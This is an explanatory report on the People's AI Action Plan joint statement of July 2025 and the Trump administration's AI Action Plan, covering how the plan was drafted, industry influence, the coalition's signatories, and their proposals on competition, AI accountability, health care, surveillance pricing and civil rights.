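# The People's AI Action Plan of July 2025

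## How the White House plan was made and what it said, January to July 2025

The People's AI Action Plan is a short joint statement on artificial intelligence policy that more than 90 American labor, consumer, civil rights, environmental and technology groups published on 22 July 2025. It came out one day before the Trump administration's own document, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the White House plan), which the groups expected to serve the technology industry. Their website links to reports, bills and legal filings in which individual signatories explain what they want. The joint statement responds to a policy that took shape over the preceding six months.

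President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. He had already revoked the main AI order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. The new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", started a review of what agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave Trump's staff 180 days to produce an action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a small unit with no budget authority over other agencies, was responsible for writing the plan.

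On 6 February OSTP and the National Science Foundation issued a request for information, a public call for suggestions, open until 15 March. NITRD, the federal computing-research office that handled the responses, describes the purpose as finding policies that would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The administration had therefore chosen its direction before any company answered, which limits what one can infer when a company's request appears in the plan.

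### What the companies asked for, and the fight over state laws

OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, filed its answer on 13 March. It wanted federal law to override state law, which is called preemption. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the Department of Commerce would get relief from state rules on the security of the most capable models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and conceded in a footnote that overriding them would take an act of Congress. It proposed keeping Biden's three-tier ranking of countries for access to American AI technology, but moving more countries into the top tier and continuing to shut out China. It also asked the government to preserve AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, speed up the building of infrastructure, and use more AI itself.

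Google's requests overlapped with these. In a comparison of submissions, the law and policy journal Just Security quotes the company asking for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models (the most advanced ones) and a national approach to privacy. Google also wanted whoever deploys a model to be liable for its misuse, and opposed disclosure rules that might expose trade secrets. The Business Roundtable, a trade group of chief executives, sought "Federal AI legislation with strong preemption" and argued that any new rule should fill an identified gap and require little reporting.

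The companies disagreed on some points, as Meyer (2025) noted in *Fortune* two days after the deadline. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dissented most sharply. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that Anthropic argued that if AI systems turn out to pose critical national security risks, developers should have to test for them. Anthropic also wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Meta, which gives its weights away, opposed export controls on open models.

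While OSTP was drafting the plan, Republicans in Congress added a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing those laws for ten years. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, says the White House had supported it. The Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, so the administration lost its route to preempting state AI laws about three weeks before it published the plan.

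### What the plan contains

The White House plan is 28 pages long and recommends more than 90 actions under three pillars. The first is meant to speed up innovation, the second to get data centers, chip factories and power supply built in the United States, and the third to spread American AI abroad while keeping it from rivals. The plan has no force of law. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who organized the writing, told the interview newsletter Statecraft that the text contains no "shalls", only strong recommendations to agencies that already have the legal powers and money to act. Alongside the plan, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind federal agencies. One is directed against what the administration calls "woke AI" in government, another speeds up federal permits for data centers, and the third promotes exports of American AI technology.

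In *The Trump AI Action Plan is Deregulation Framed as Innovation*, Branch, Beller and Slocum (2025) objected to much the same provisions as the coalition: the pressure on state laws, the weakening of agency enforcement, the politicizing of technical standards, and the fast-tracking of data centers on public land. The wording of each provision is in AGORA's archive copy of the plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

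Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems, would get permits faster. Agencies would create new "categorical exclusions", which exempt a class of projects from full review under the National Environmental Policy Act. They would explore a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would not require developers to notify the government before construction. They would also streamline or reduce rules under the Clean Air Act and other environmental laws, and offer federal land for data centers and their power plants.

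The plan stops short of preempting state law. Agencies that hand out discretionary AI-related funds would consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its own work. The same passage says the government does not want to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but it does not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one. IAPP thought the funding condition took the moratorium idea as far as it could go without Congress, and could not tell whether it would affect any existing program.

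The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would review every investigation begun under Biden for "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It would also review final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and seek to change or cancel any that impose such a burden. The second review surprised IAPP more, because reopening a settled case is complex and involves the courts.

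The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many companies use to find and reduce the dangers of their systems. In one sentence, the plan calls for NIST to remove the guide's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The plan also contains provisions that its defenders can fairly cite. It describes a "worker-first AI agenda", with a research hub at the Department of Labor to track AI's effect on jobs and discretionary money to retrain people whom AI displaces. It recommends a federal research program on how AI models work internally and how to control them, more government capacity to evaluate models, and guidance for courts on fabricated evidence. The labor provisions, though, consist of study, training and pilot projects, and would place no new duty on employers.

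### Did industry write it?

Critics responded quickly. The AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations* includes the bluntest version of their charge, that the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires". The phrase combines three claims that need different evidence: that companies had access to the people drafting the plan, that the plan gives companies what they asked for, and that companies wrote the text themselves, which is a much stronger claim than the other two.

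OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the administration "incredibly accessible" for detailed talks on AI strategy, in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. The technology industry was also spending heavily on lobbying. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights* reproduces figures from the nonprofit Issue One, which put spending by eight of the largest companies in 2025 at $36 million, or about $320,000 for each day Congress sat. Meta spent the most, $13.8 million, and had hired 86 lobbyists. Nvidia's spending rose 388% from the year before, and OpenAI's rose 44%. These sums cover all the companies' lobbying, including on the budget bill, so they cannot show how much the companies influenced the plan.

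Everyone else had a weaker form of access, the chance to submit written comments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank with its own proposals for AI policy, used AI to extract recommendations from all the responses. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 10,068 submissions, of which 9,313 (about 93%) came from individuals. About 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, many of them discussing the effect on artists. IFP judged over 90% to be very short, negative and without substance. It selected 721 submissions from organizations as likely to contain real policy ideas and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. The leading AI developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

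Carvão and colleagues sorted the same responses with a language model, after comparing two models that agreed on the type of respondent about 99% of the time and on the respondent's outlook about 85% of the time. The researchers then read 45 submissions closely. They found that industry broadly supported American leadership and opposed a patchwork of state laws, but was divided on how much oversight to accept, with venture capital firms the most hostile to it. Few companies mentioned discrimination or legal redress, which were central for civil rights groups. The paper's count of 9,318 "civil society" comments needs careful reading because the category includes private individuals, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase. The paper dates from June 2025, before the plan was released, so it can't show which requests were met.

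IAPP compared the final text with about 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, academics, professional bodies and state or local governments. (This number is the total minus the 9,313 individuals IFP counted.) IAPP found that the plan included three widely shared requests, which were AI education and retraining, investment in data centers and the power grid, and collaboration between government and the private sector. Universities as well as companies had asked for some of these. The plan left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, which were also common requests. IAPP traced other items mainly to the administration itself. Few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority, and the plan went further than the comments on chip manufacturing, export controls and military use.

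The plan's text matches some specific requests but not others. The requests below were reported by Just Security and by Carvão and colleagues, except for Meta's request on copyright, which was reported in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

| Request | Who made it | What the White House plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Business Roundtable | No override; possible limits on federal money for some states |
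| Faster permits for data centers | OpenAI; Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Exclusions from environmental review; use of federal land |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing on copyright |
| A national approach to privacy | Google | No privacy legislation |
| Support for openly available models | Meta, IBM; Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group | Support, with the choice to release left to the developer |
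| A center for sharing news of AI security threats | True Ventures, a venture capital firm | Such a center, under the Department of Homeland Security |
| Required security tests if models pose critical risks | Anthropic | Government evaluations; no general duty on developers |

The threat-sharing center is the closest match, since the firm and the plan use the same name for it, but such centers have existed in other industries for decades and the idea would occur to anyone who knew them. On copyright, the plan gave nothing to the thousands of artists and writers or to the companies, although Trump sided with the companies in his speech at the launch. The "woke AI" order, part of the same package, even annoyed the companies. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) otherwise describes the plan as the industry's dream, but it quotes Peter Leroe-Muñoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership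 Group, a business association, complaining that in the order "politics are infecting the discussion around the technical aspects".

A later study, however, gives the critics more support. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) applied topic modeling, a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together, to the comments and the plan. It concluded that the plan mainly reflects private-sector concerns with security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about AI's effect on life appear less. This is good evidence about whose subjects the drafters took up, but weaker evidence that they favored the private sector, because two documents can share a topic and disagree about it. Individuals also wrote overwhelmingly about copyright, so the decision to leave that subject out of the plan probably explains much of the gap.

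Even a close match would not show what caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier scholarship that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, in which an industry controls its regulators. In the paper's sample of 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters once comment length was held constant. The paper found little support for the idea that companies win through public comments alone. It also cites research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Its data do not cover private meetings.

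Ball gives the main account of who wrote the plan in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He says that OSTP "held the pen" and that he held it personally for most of the process, which let him decide between agencies when their edits conflicted. He had done most of the research behind the plan before he joined the White House. By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the published version, and he spent the next two and a half months taking it through the government. Each agency saw the passages that concerned it, and offices inside the White House saw the whole text about a month before release. He found many of the public comments helpful and a few extremely helpful, including specific proposals on power for data centers. After reading comments from groups that represent dairy farmers, he wanted to add a section on agriculture, but he dropped it because he didn't have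 ideas he believed in.

Ball has an obvious interest in being known as the author, and the interviewer did not ask him whether any company had supplied wording. Still, his account is detailed and fits the dates. It also allows for plenty of outside influence, since he describes the plan as the work of many "intellectual entrepreneurial ventures" at once and advises outsiders to look for unusual coalitions. Not all of that influence came from companies. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge calls the plan a "handout" to entrenched companies but grants that some experts' comments had reached the White House, citing the plan's support for AI evaluations.

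The evidence firmly supports the claim that industry had access. It partly supports the claim that the plan matched what industry wanted. The plan follows industry's general direction and includes several of its requests, but it omits copyright and offers only a weak substitute for preemption. There is no direct evidence that companies wrote the text, and the one detailed account of the drafting points to a government adviser. IAPP compared themes and Karakanta and colleagues compared topics, and neither method would detect borrowed sentences. Finding those would require comparing the successive drafts with the companies' submissions and their correspondence with the White House.

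## The joint statement of 22 July 2025 and its signatories

The coalition responded to the White House's plan before the plan was published. AI Now Institute released the coalition's text, which is about 500 words long, on 22 July 2025. It contains a mission of three short paragraphs, a note on the form of the People's AI Action Plan, and a longer background section on the industry's influence over AI policy.

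### What the signatories asked for

The opening principle is that American AI must deliver "first and foremost for the American people". Few people in Washington would dispute that, and the White House plan also makes promises to workers. The disagreement begins in the next sentence, where the signatories object to "Big Tech and Big Oil lobbyists" writing the rules for AI and the economy. They presumably mention oil companies because data centers have increased demand for fossil fuels. The signatories fear for freedom and equality, the well-being of workers and families, and clean air and water.

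The second paragraph lists what the people and the economy need. For the people, it lists stable jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, and clean, affordable and reliable energy. For the economy, it lists innovation, fair competition and relief from technology monopolies. The signatories include innovation because they reject what they call a "false choice between safety and innovation". Ryan Gerety defended the same idea a day later in the podcast *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (Hendrix, 2025). Gerety directs the Athena Coalition, a signatory that organizes against the power of Amazon and similar companies. Gerety argued that guardrails steer companies toward useful innovation, and that deregulation would therefore leave the country with a worse technology sector. Gerety gave no example of a rule that had worked this way, and many companies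 had told the White House the opposite.

The mission ends with four aims, which the signatories do not define: "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". The first three fit the list of needs fairly well, but "security for all" is harder to place because it could mean safety from harmful products, from police and immigration surveillance, or from foreign rivals.

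As background, the signatories describe Trump's January executive order as a "massive handout" to the technology industry. They write that companies then lobbied against regulation, sought ten years of immunity from state AI laws, and sent a "wishlist" to the people drafting the administration's plan. Their conclusion that tech billionaires wrote that plan goes beyond the evidence on its drafting.

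The signatories also state in the background, without giving figures, that AI systems are "overwhelmingly" deployed in coercive and high-stakes settings such as immigration and policing. As a count of AI systems, this is hard to believe, because so many of them filter spam, rank search results or answer questions. The claim would be easier to defend if they meant that some of the gravest harms happen in those settings.

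### Who should decide where AI is used

The signatories want teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the most affected communities to "drive the decision-making processes" on where and how institutions use AI. They add that these people may decide that some AI technologies are "never used at all". Of the claims in the background, these two would have the largest consequences if a government acted on them.

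Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, told Hendrix that policy should put workers "in the deciding position" on whether and under what conditions employers introduce AI. She dismissed the White House plan's offer of retraining as a "feint at economic populism" because it would let employers make that decision alone.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) gave the reasoning behind her position in *Artificial Power*, a longer work that AI Now published seven weeks before the launch. They argued that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". When a bank, an employer or a court adopts a system, the people it scores often don't know about it, can't inspect it, and can't opt out or get a mistake corrected. The system therefore adds to the power of whoever deployed it. Brennan and colleagues present their case as holding whether or not the technology works well, though they also wrote that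 it often doesn't. That second claim is weaker now because models have improved a great deal, but the argument about control doesn't depend on it.

The signatories' sentence lets the people affected by a technology choose whether to refuse it, and the signatories did not list any technologies to prohibit. The sentence leaves open what happens when those people disagree. Nurses and patients may want different things from the same diagnostic tool, and so may parents at the same school. "Drive" could mean a vote, a right to bargain or a veto, and each would need a different law.

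David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's chief AI adviser, held nearly the opposite view. He compared trying to stop technology to ordering the tides to stop, and added, "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*). His argument is stronger against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it. A school that turns down an AI tutor gives no obvious advantage to China. Still, the White House plan treats rapid adoption across industry and government as part of the competition, so its defenders could reply that many such refusals would together put the US at a disadvantage.

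It is hard to know how firmly each signatory supported the right to refuse AI, which does not appear in the mission. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025), which announced the support of the think tank's Open Technology Institute, repeats the four aims but omits this right. *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), a notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also omits it and describes the coalition's goal as protecting people over company profits.

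### A call for a plan

Despite its title, the joint statement mostly calls for a plan rather than setting one out. The signatories write that "we need a People's AI Action Plan", and EPIC says it joined other groups "in calling for" one. The signatories say the "concrete pathways" will be found in the work of the endorsing organizations, which differ by subject and sector.

Groups attached work they already had. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, "contributed" a roadmap on competition policy it had written with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The institute's *Open Markets Demands a People’s AI Action Plan* also attributes three priorities to the coalition: open and competitive AI systems, transparency and oversight, and protection from exploitation. The joint statement touches on some of these subjects but has no such list, so each group could evidently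 describe the common cause in its own terms.

An organization that endorsed the joint statement accepted the statement's aims and its complaint about industry influence, but did not commit to Open Markets' proposals for breaking up concentrated companies or to anyone else's proposals. This made it easier for a teachers' union, a clean-air group and a privacy group to sign the statement without first settling their differences.

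The joint statement contains no bills, budgets or deadlines, and assigns no tasks to any agency. A member of Congress who fully agreed with it would not know what legislation to introduce. The White House plan, by contrast, assigns specific tasks to specific agencies. The list of signatories also does not show how many of them support any one proposal on the website.

Some of the same groups had used this method before. On 20 May 2024, EPIC and 52 other organizations and advocates published a "shadow report" in reply to an AI policy roadmap from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. According to EPIC (2024), the report directed Congress to 206 existing resources on subjects such as competition, the environment and the treatment of disabled people and immigrants. Friends of the Earth's copy of the report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), credits 13 organizations as contributors,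 nine of which were on the coalition's list in July 2025. Unlike the 2025 coalition, which had to guess the contents of the plan it was answering, the 2024 groups had already seen Schumer's text.

### How the coalition came together

Myers West told Hendrix on 23 July, a few hours after the White House plan came out, that AI Now and other organizations had guessed what was coming from "what the tea leaves were telling us" and "co-convened" a group around an alternative. She did not say who wrote the joint statement or how the groups agreed on its wording.

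The coalition was well informed about the direction of Trump's plan because of leaks, which Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, collected on launch day. Axios had reported that the plan would reduce regulatory burdens and overhaul permitting, Politico had reported that it would cut environmental requirements for data centers, and Nextgov/FCW had named the subjects of Trump's three executive orders. All of this proved correct. The coalition could not yet know about the parts of the plan that some of its members might have liked, such as the research on how models work.

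The network already existed too. *Artificial Power* acknowledges contributions or feedback from staff or members of 18 other organizations that signed the joint statement, including Data & Society, MediaJustice, TechTonic Justice and Public Citizen.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. In 2021 the FTC invited its leaders to advise the agency on AI. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022, relies on foundation grants and accepts no corporate money. It has continued to organize since the plan's release, and in October 2026 it held a similarly named "People's AI Assembly" with the media group More Perfect Union. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, argued there that AI's rapid spread is not inevitable.

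Public Citizen, which issued the launch announcement with AI Now, is much older than AI Now. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and it lobbies, conducts research and brings lawsuits. According to its *About Us* page, Public Citizen has 1 million members and supporters and takes no government or corporate money.

Amba Kak, who leads AI Now with Myers West, held a call with reporters on launch day. O'Brien and Swenson report that she expected the White House plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". She predicted that whenever people asked about jobs, air, water or children, the answer would be "But what about China?" She urged Americans to reject the idea that the government overregulates the industry.

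Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* also quotes leaders with different concerns. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the administration's policy a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech" and took the Senate's vote against the state-law moratorium as proof that the public wanted rules. The vote was lopsided, but it concerned one provision, and senators can oppose a ban on state laws without wanting the coalition's alternative. Cathy Kennedy, president of the union National Nurses United, said that nurses objected to patients being "guinea pigs for unregulated and untested AI technology". Her statement was the most conditional in the announcement, because she supported AI that helps nurses care for patients but opposed its use to cut labor costs.

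KeShaun Pearson, the director of Memphis Community Against Pollution, spoke for people who live near AI infrastructure. Pearson said AI data centers were accelerating environmental damage and that progress should not depend on extracting life from "historically oppressed communities".

### Who signed

The list that AI Now Institute published has 88 names. The examples below show how varied they are.

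| Kind of group | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Unions | AFT, which represents teachers, health workers and public employees; Service Employees International Union (SEIU); Writers Guild of America East; American Association of University Professors |
| Consumer and antitrust groups | Public Citizen; Consumer Federation of America; American Economic Liberties Project; Open Markets Institute |
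| Privacy and internet policy groups | EPIC; Center for Democracy & Technology; Public Knowledge; Fight for the Future |
| Civil rights and disability groups | Color Of Change; Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law; Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund; New Disabled South |
| Environmental groups | Friends of the Earth; Center for Biological Diversity; Clean Air Council; Memphis Community Against Pollution |
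| Research institutes | AI Now Institute; Data & Society; Distributed AI Research Institute |
| Parents | Mothers Against Media Addiction |
| Technology workers | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice; Tech Workers Coalition; Collective Action in Tech |
| Investors and churches | Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility; United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry |

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how many people they represent. SEIU and AFT have millions of members between them, but each counts as one signatory, as does *Blood in the Machine*, the newsletter of Brian Merchant, a journalist who also holds a residency at AI Now. Unions are a small part of the list by count, though probably the largest by membership. Their positions on AI also differ. Hendrix noted that AFT and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had AI ventures of their own, and that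 construction unions were eager to build data centers.

Sources give several totals for the signatories. The launch announcement gives "90+" but lists 88 names. The list omits at least two supporters. The Open Technology Institute announced on 22 July that it had signed, and Common Dreams counted National Nurses United among the coalition's members. Adding both brings the total to 90.

Early on 23 July, O'Brien and Swenson reported for the Associated Press that 95 groups had signed the statement on Tuesday, 22 July. By that afternoon, the same paragraph of their article, *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ ditches Biden guardrails, ‘red tape’* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025), gave the number as "more than 100 groups", still dated to Tuesday. Myers West also gave a figure of over 100 on 23 July. Most likely, more groups joined after the launch and the reporters updated the number without changing the day.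 The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *People's AI Action Plan* (2025), last edited in March 2026, puts the total at "130+". That figure is plausible, but the entry doesn't name the groups, so it can't be checked against the launch list.

Some prominent organizations are not among the 88 signatories. The AFL-CIO is absent, although AFT, SEIU and the Writers Guild of America East belong to it. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the Teamsters and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA are also absent. The list does not include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or the NAACP, which are among the best-known groups working on civil liberties, digital rights and racial equality.

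The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which focus on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, are not among the signatories. The joint statement does not mention that risk. Its examples concern schools, workplaces, hospitals, policing and children's screens.

A launch-day list doesn't show whether a missing organization declined, hadn't heard about the effort or joined later. Absence did not mean support for the White House. In an email to supporters later in 2025, the AFL-CIO called the White House plan a "massive giveaway to Big Tech", and that October it issued its own principles. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for worker input from the research stage onward and enforceable rules on employers, which is close to what Myers West wanted.

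Some groups that had not signed the statement later worked with its signatories. The Economic Policy Institute published a letter urging Congress to act, which the AFL-CIO, CWA and the Future of Life Institute joined alongside AFT, Data & Society and the Consumer Federation of America. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate a declaration of 34 principles on AI that AFT and Public Citizen signed. Dawn reports that the declaration's supporters also included the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. No prominent conservative organization signed the July 2025 statement, although Republican senators had voted almost unanimously to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.

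## The policies the signatories proposed

The signatories' concrete demands are in about 50 documents linked from the coalition's website. The documents include a model bill, a union's list of rights, a lawsuit and a guide for local organizers. Some demands would need an act of Congress, while a state utility regulator, a hospital or a single judge could carry out others.

### Competition

The Open Markets Institute's roadmap with Mozilla, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, dates from October 2024. Mozilla's *Unlocking AI research* credits it to Max von Thun and Daniel Hanley. The roadmap starts from the cost of training an advanced model. Most developers can't afford enough computing power, so they turn to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the largest companies in cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). In an early deal of this kind, covered in AI Now Institute's *Heads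 I Win, Tails You Lose*, Microsoft provided OpenAI with cloud services at a fraction of the cost. In return, OpenAI committed billions of dollars to Microsoft's cloud and gave up a share of its future revenue.

Von Thun and Hanley want competition authorities to investigate such partnerships as they would mergers, and to block or undo those that entrench a dominant company. American authorities could begin without new legislation, because the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, already covers purchases of a minority stake. They also propose structural separation, which bars one company from owning connected stages of a supply chain. Google, for example, might have to sell its cloud business if it wanted to keep making AI models. The AI Now Institute, in the roadmap chapter of *Artificial Power*, would also stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

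Cloud companies would have to serve every AI developer on similar terms, with no special rates for their own products or their partners. American law has long placed this duty, called common carriage, on businesses such as telephone companies and grain elevators. Von Thun and Hanley admit that applying it to Google or Microsoft is untested. Customers would also have the right to move their data to a rival provider, and providers would have to make their systems work with one another's.

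One objection is that new AI companies get started through these partnerships. Microsoft's money made OpenAI dependent, but it also funded a rival to Google. In its response to the White House's request for information, the Open Markets Institute argued that a fairer market would help the United States lead in AI and strengthen national security. That may be true in general, but it leaves open who would finance new companies like OpenAI.

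Von Thun and Hanley say more about delays in antitrust cases. The European Commission took seven years to decide its case on Google's shopping service, and big American monopoly cases can last five years or more. The two therefore favor rules that bind dominant companies before anyone has to prove an abuse in court. Congress has considered bills to create such rules but has not passed them.

### Putting the burden of proof on companies

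Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) is broader. The groups want agencies to enforce existing laws against AI companies without waiting for Congress. They also want bans on some uses of AI, including emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, and fully automated hiring and firing. A ban is simple to enforce because a regulator only has to show that a company did the forbidden thing. The groups distrust regulation that relies mainly on audits, especially when a company audits itself or pays a contractor to do it.

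For other uses, the groups model their proposal on drug approval. A drug company tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, gets permission to test it on people, completes three phases of clinical trials, and applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. About one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials are approved. An AI company would likewise have to document the harms it can foresee, explain how it will reduce them, and show that its system works as advertised before a regulator would let it release the system. After release, independent auditors would assess the system every year, and the public could read their findings.

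A drug has a few intended uses, while a general-purpose model has too many for any trial to cover. Years of testing would also take longer than the model stays in use. Accountable Tech, AI Now, and EPIC anticipated some of these objections. They wrote that they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI", that AI rules must move much faster, and that a tool for detecting disease needs different tests from a program that screens job applicants. This answers the objection for products with one purpose, but it does not settle what evidence would be enough for a large language model, which is the hardest case.

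The idea had some official support under Biden. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, quoted the framework approvingly and agreed that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner".

By 2025 the AI Now Institute had moved to examples closer to household concerns, and its newer list of bans covers using AI to deny health insurance claims and to replace public school teachers. The institute says campaigners need issues people know from their own lives, which technical talk of bias and talk of human extinction have not provided. It also proposes that councils of people affected by an AI system have a say in whether an institution uses it at all. The proposal is one of the documents' few attempts to give the right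 to refuse AI a legal form, but it doesn't specify whether a council could veto a system or only advise.

AI Now wants agencies to make companies delete illegally obtained data and any models they trained on it. This remedy dates from the first Trump administration, and the FTC has used it in several cases. AI Now would also bar companies that repeatedly break the law from selling AI to the federal government.

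### Hospitals

National Nurses United published a bill of rights for nurses and patients in April 2024. Under it, a regulator would have to test and approve new technology before hospitals could buy it. Patients would have to opt in before anyone used AI to diagnose or treat them. Nurses could use their clinical judgment to override an AI system's decision without risking discipline. Unions could bargain over whether and how a hospital would adopt a technology before the hospital chose one.

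A union that is strong enough can win the bargaining right without a new law. According to the AI Now Institute, nurses at University of Southern California hospitals won a promise that AI would not replace them. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care company, stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were.

National Nurses United also surveyed its members. Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare* reports that 29% of nurses said they can't override or change what an algorithm records about wounds or pain. The figure may not hold for American nurses in general, since it comes from one union's members, but even a much lower figure would be a good reason to give nurses an override. The survey result is weaker support for the "immediate pause" on AI in health care that the union's president,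 Deborah Burger, called for based on the findings.

A pause would also hold back tools that help patients. The American Nurses Association, the profession's other main voice, is more welcoming of AI. In *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, it describes AI as something that "augments, supports, and streamlines" expert care. The union, National Nurses United, replies in *Risky Business* that almost no AI undergoes the testing a new drug must pass. This overstates the gap, because the FDA reviews many AI products sold as medical devices, particularly for reading scans. The union's demand is strongest for software that sets staffing levels or flags patients at risk, much of which does escape such review.

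### Prices and wages

Surveillance pricing means using data about one person to set the price that person sees. With surveillance wages, an app uses such data to offer each worker the lowest pay that worker is likely to accept. The FTC found that the technology needed for surveillance pricing has spread, and that selling online can make the practice harder to detect.

The American Economic Liberties Project's *Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025), which several groups wrote together, begins with news that the grocery chain Kroger was exploring facial recognition in its stores. It then describes a hypothetical shopper who pays more for milk because an algorithm has judged that the shopper will. Hepner (2026), testifying before the Senate Judiciary Committee, gave other examples, including higher fares for people flying to a funeral and higher prices on baby thermometers for new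 parents. Most of these examples describe what a company could do. The evidence on wages is firmer. AI Now Institute (2025) and its co-authors cite an audit by workers for the delivery service Shipt, who found that an opaque formula made their pay unpredictable and often lower. They also cite a dispute at IBM in Japan, where a union discovered that its members' performance scores averaged 63.6%, against 100% for other employees.

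The proposed ban targets prices and wages that a company tailors to an individual. AI Now Institute and its co-authors would still allow student and senior discounts, bulk discounts and rewards for repeat purchases. A company could also base pay on disclosed criteria directly related to job performance or the cost of living, but it would have to prove that the exception applied. The American Economic Liberties Project's *New Report on “Surveillance Pricing” Exposes Harm to Workers and Consumers* (2025) calls on state lawmakers to pass such bans and on state enforcers to use existing law in the meantime.

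Economists would point out that personalized pricing can also lower prices. A seller that charges rich customers more may be able to sell to poor ones at a price they can afford, and a ban would end both practices. The exemption for group discounts preserves some of this benefit, though they are less precisely targeted. A ban's reach would also depend on its definitions. The Roosevelt Institute's *Keeping an Eye on Surveillance Pricing and Wage Legislation* quotes a federal bill from Representatives Greg Casar and Rashida Tlaib in which "surveillance data" includes a person's behavior. Past purchases are behavior, so whether stores could still offer ordinary loyalty discounts would depend on how well Congress wrote the exceptions.

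### Discrimination and harm to children

In December 2023 the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023) published the Online Civil Rights Act, a model bill that would forbid developers and users of algorithmic systems from discriminating. The drafters adapted much of it from earlier bills, including a bipartisan privacy bill that had stalled in Congress. Developers would have to evaluate a system before release and assess its effects afterward. They would also owe a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, according to TheHub.news' *Lawyers' Committee Debuts New Legislation Protecting Civil Rights*.

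The bill therefore gives audits a central role, which the Zero Trust framework advises against. The framework also requires yearly independent audits, so the disagreement is over how much audits can achieve without bans.

Damon Hewitt, the committee's president, said legislators could adopt the bill "in whole, or at least in part". If each state adopted a different part, companies would face the patchwork of laws that industry had complained about to the White House. Public Knowledge's *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan* concedes that a patchwork "might eventually become burdensome". The group would accept a national standard that replaced state laws if the standard were enforceable and better than existing state laws. At least one signatory therefore objected to preemption without federal rules rather than to preemption as such.

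The documents on children include a lawsuit, Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She argued that the chatbot was a defective product and that its makers had failed to warn families of its dangers. She asked for damages and court orders that would change how the company treated children.

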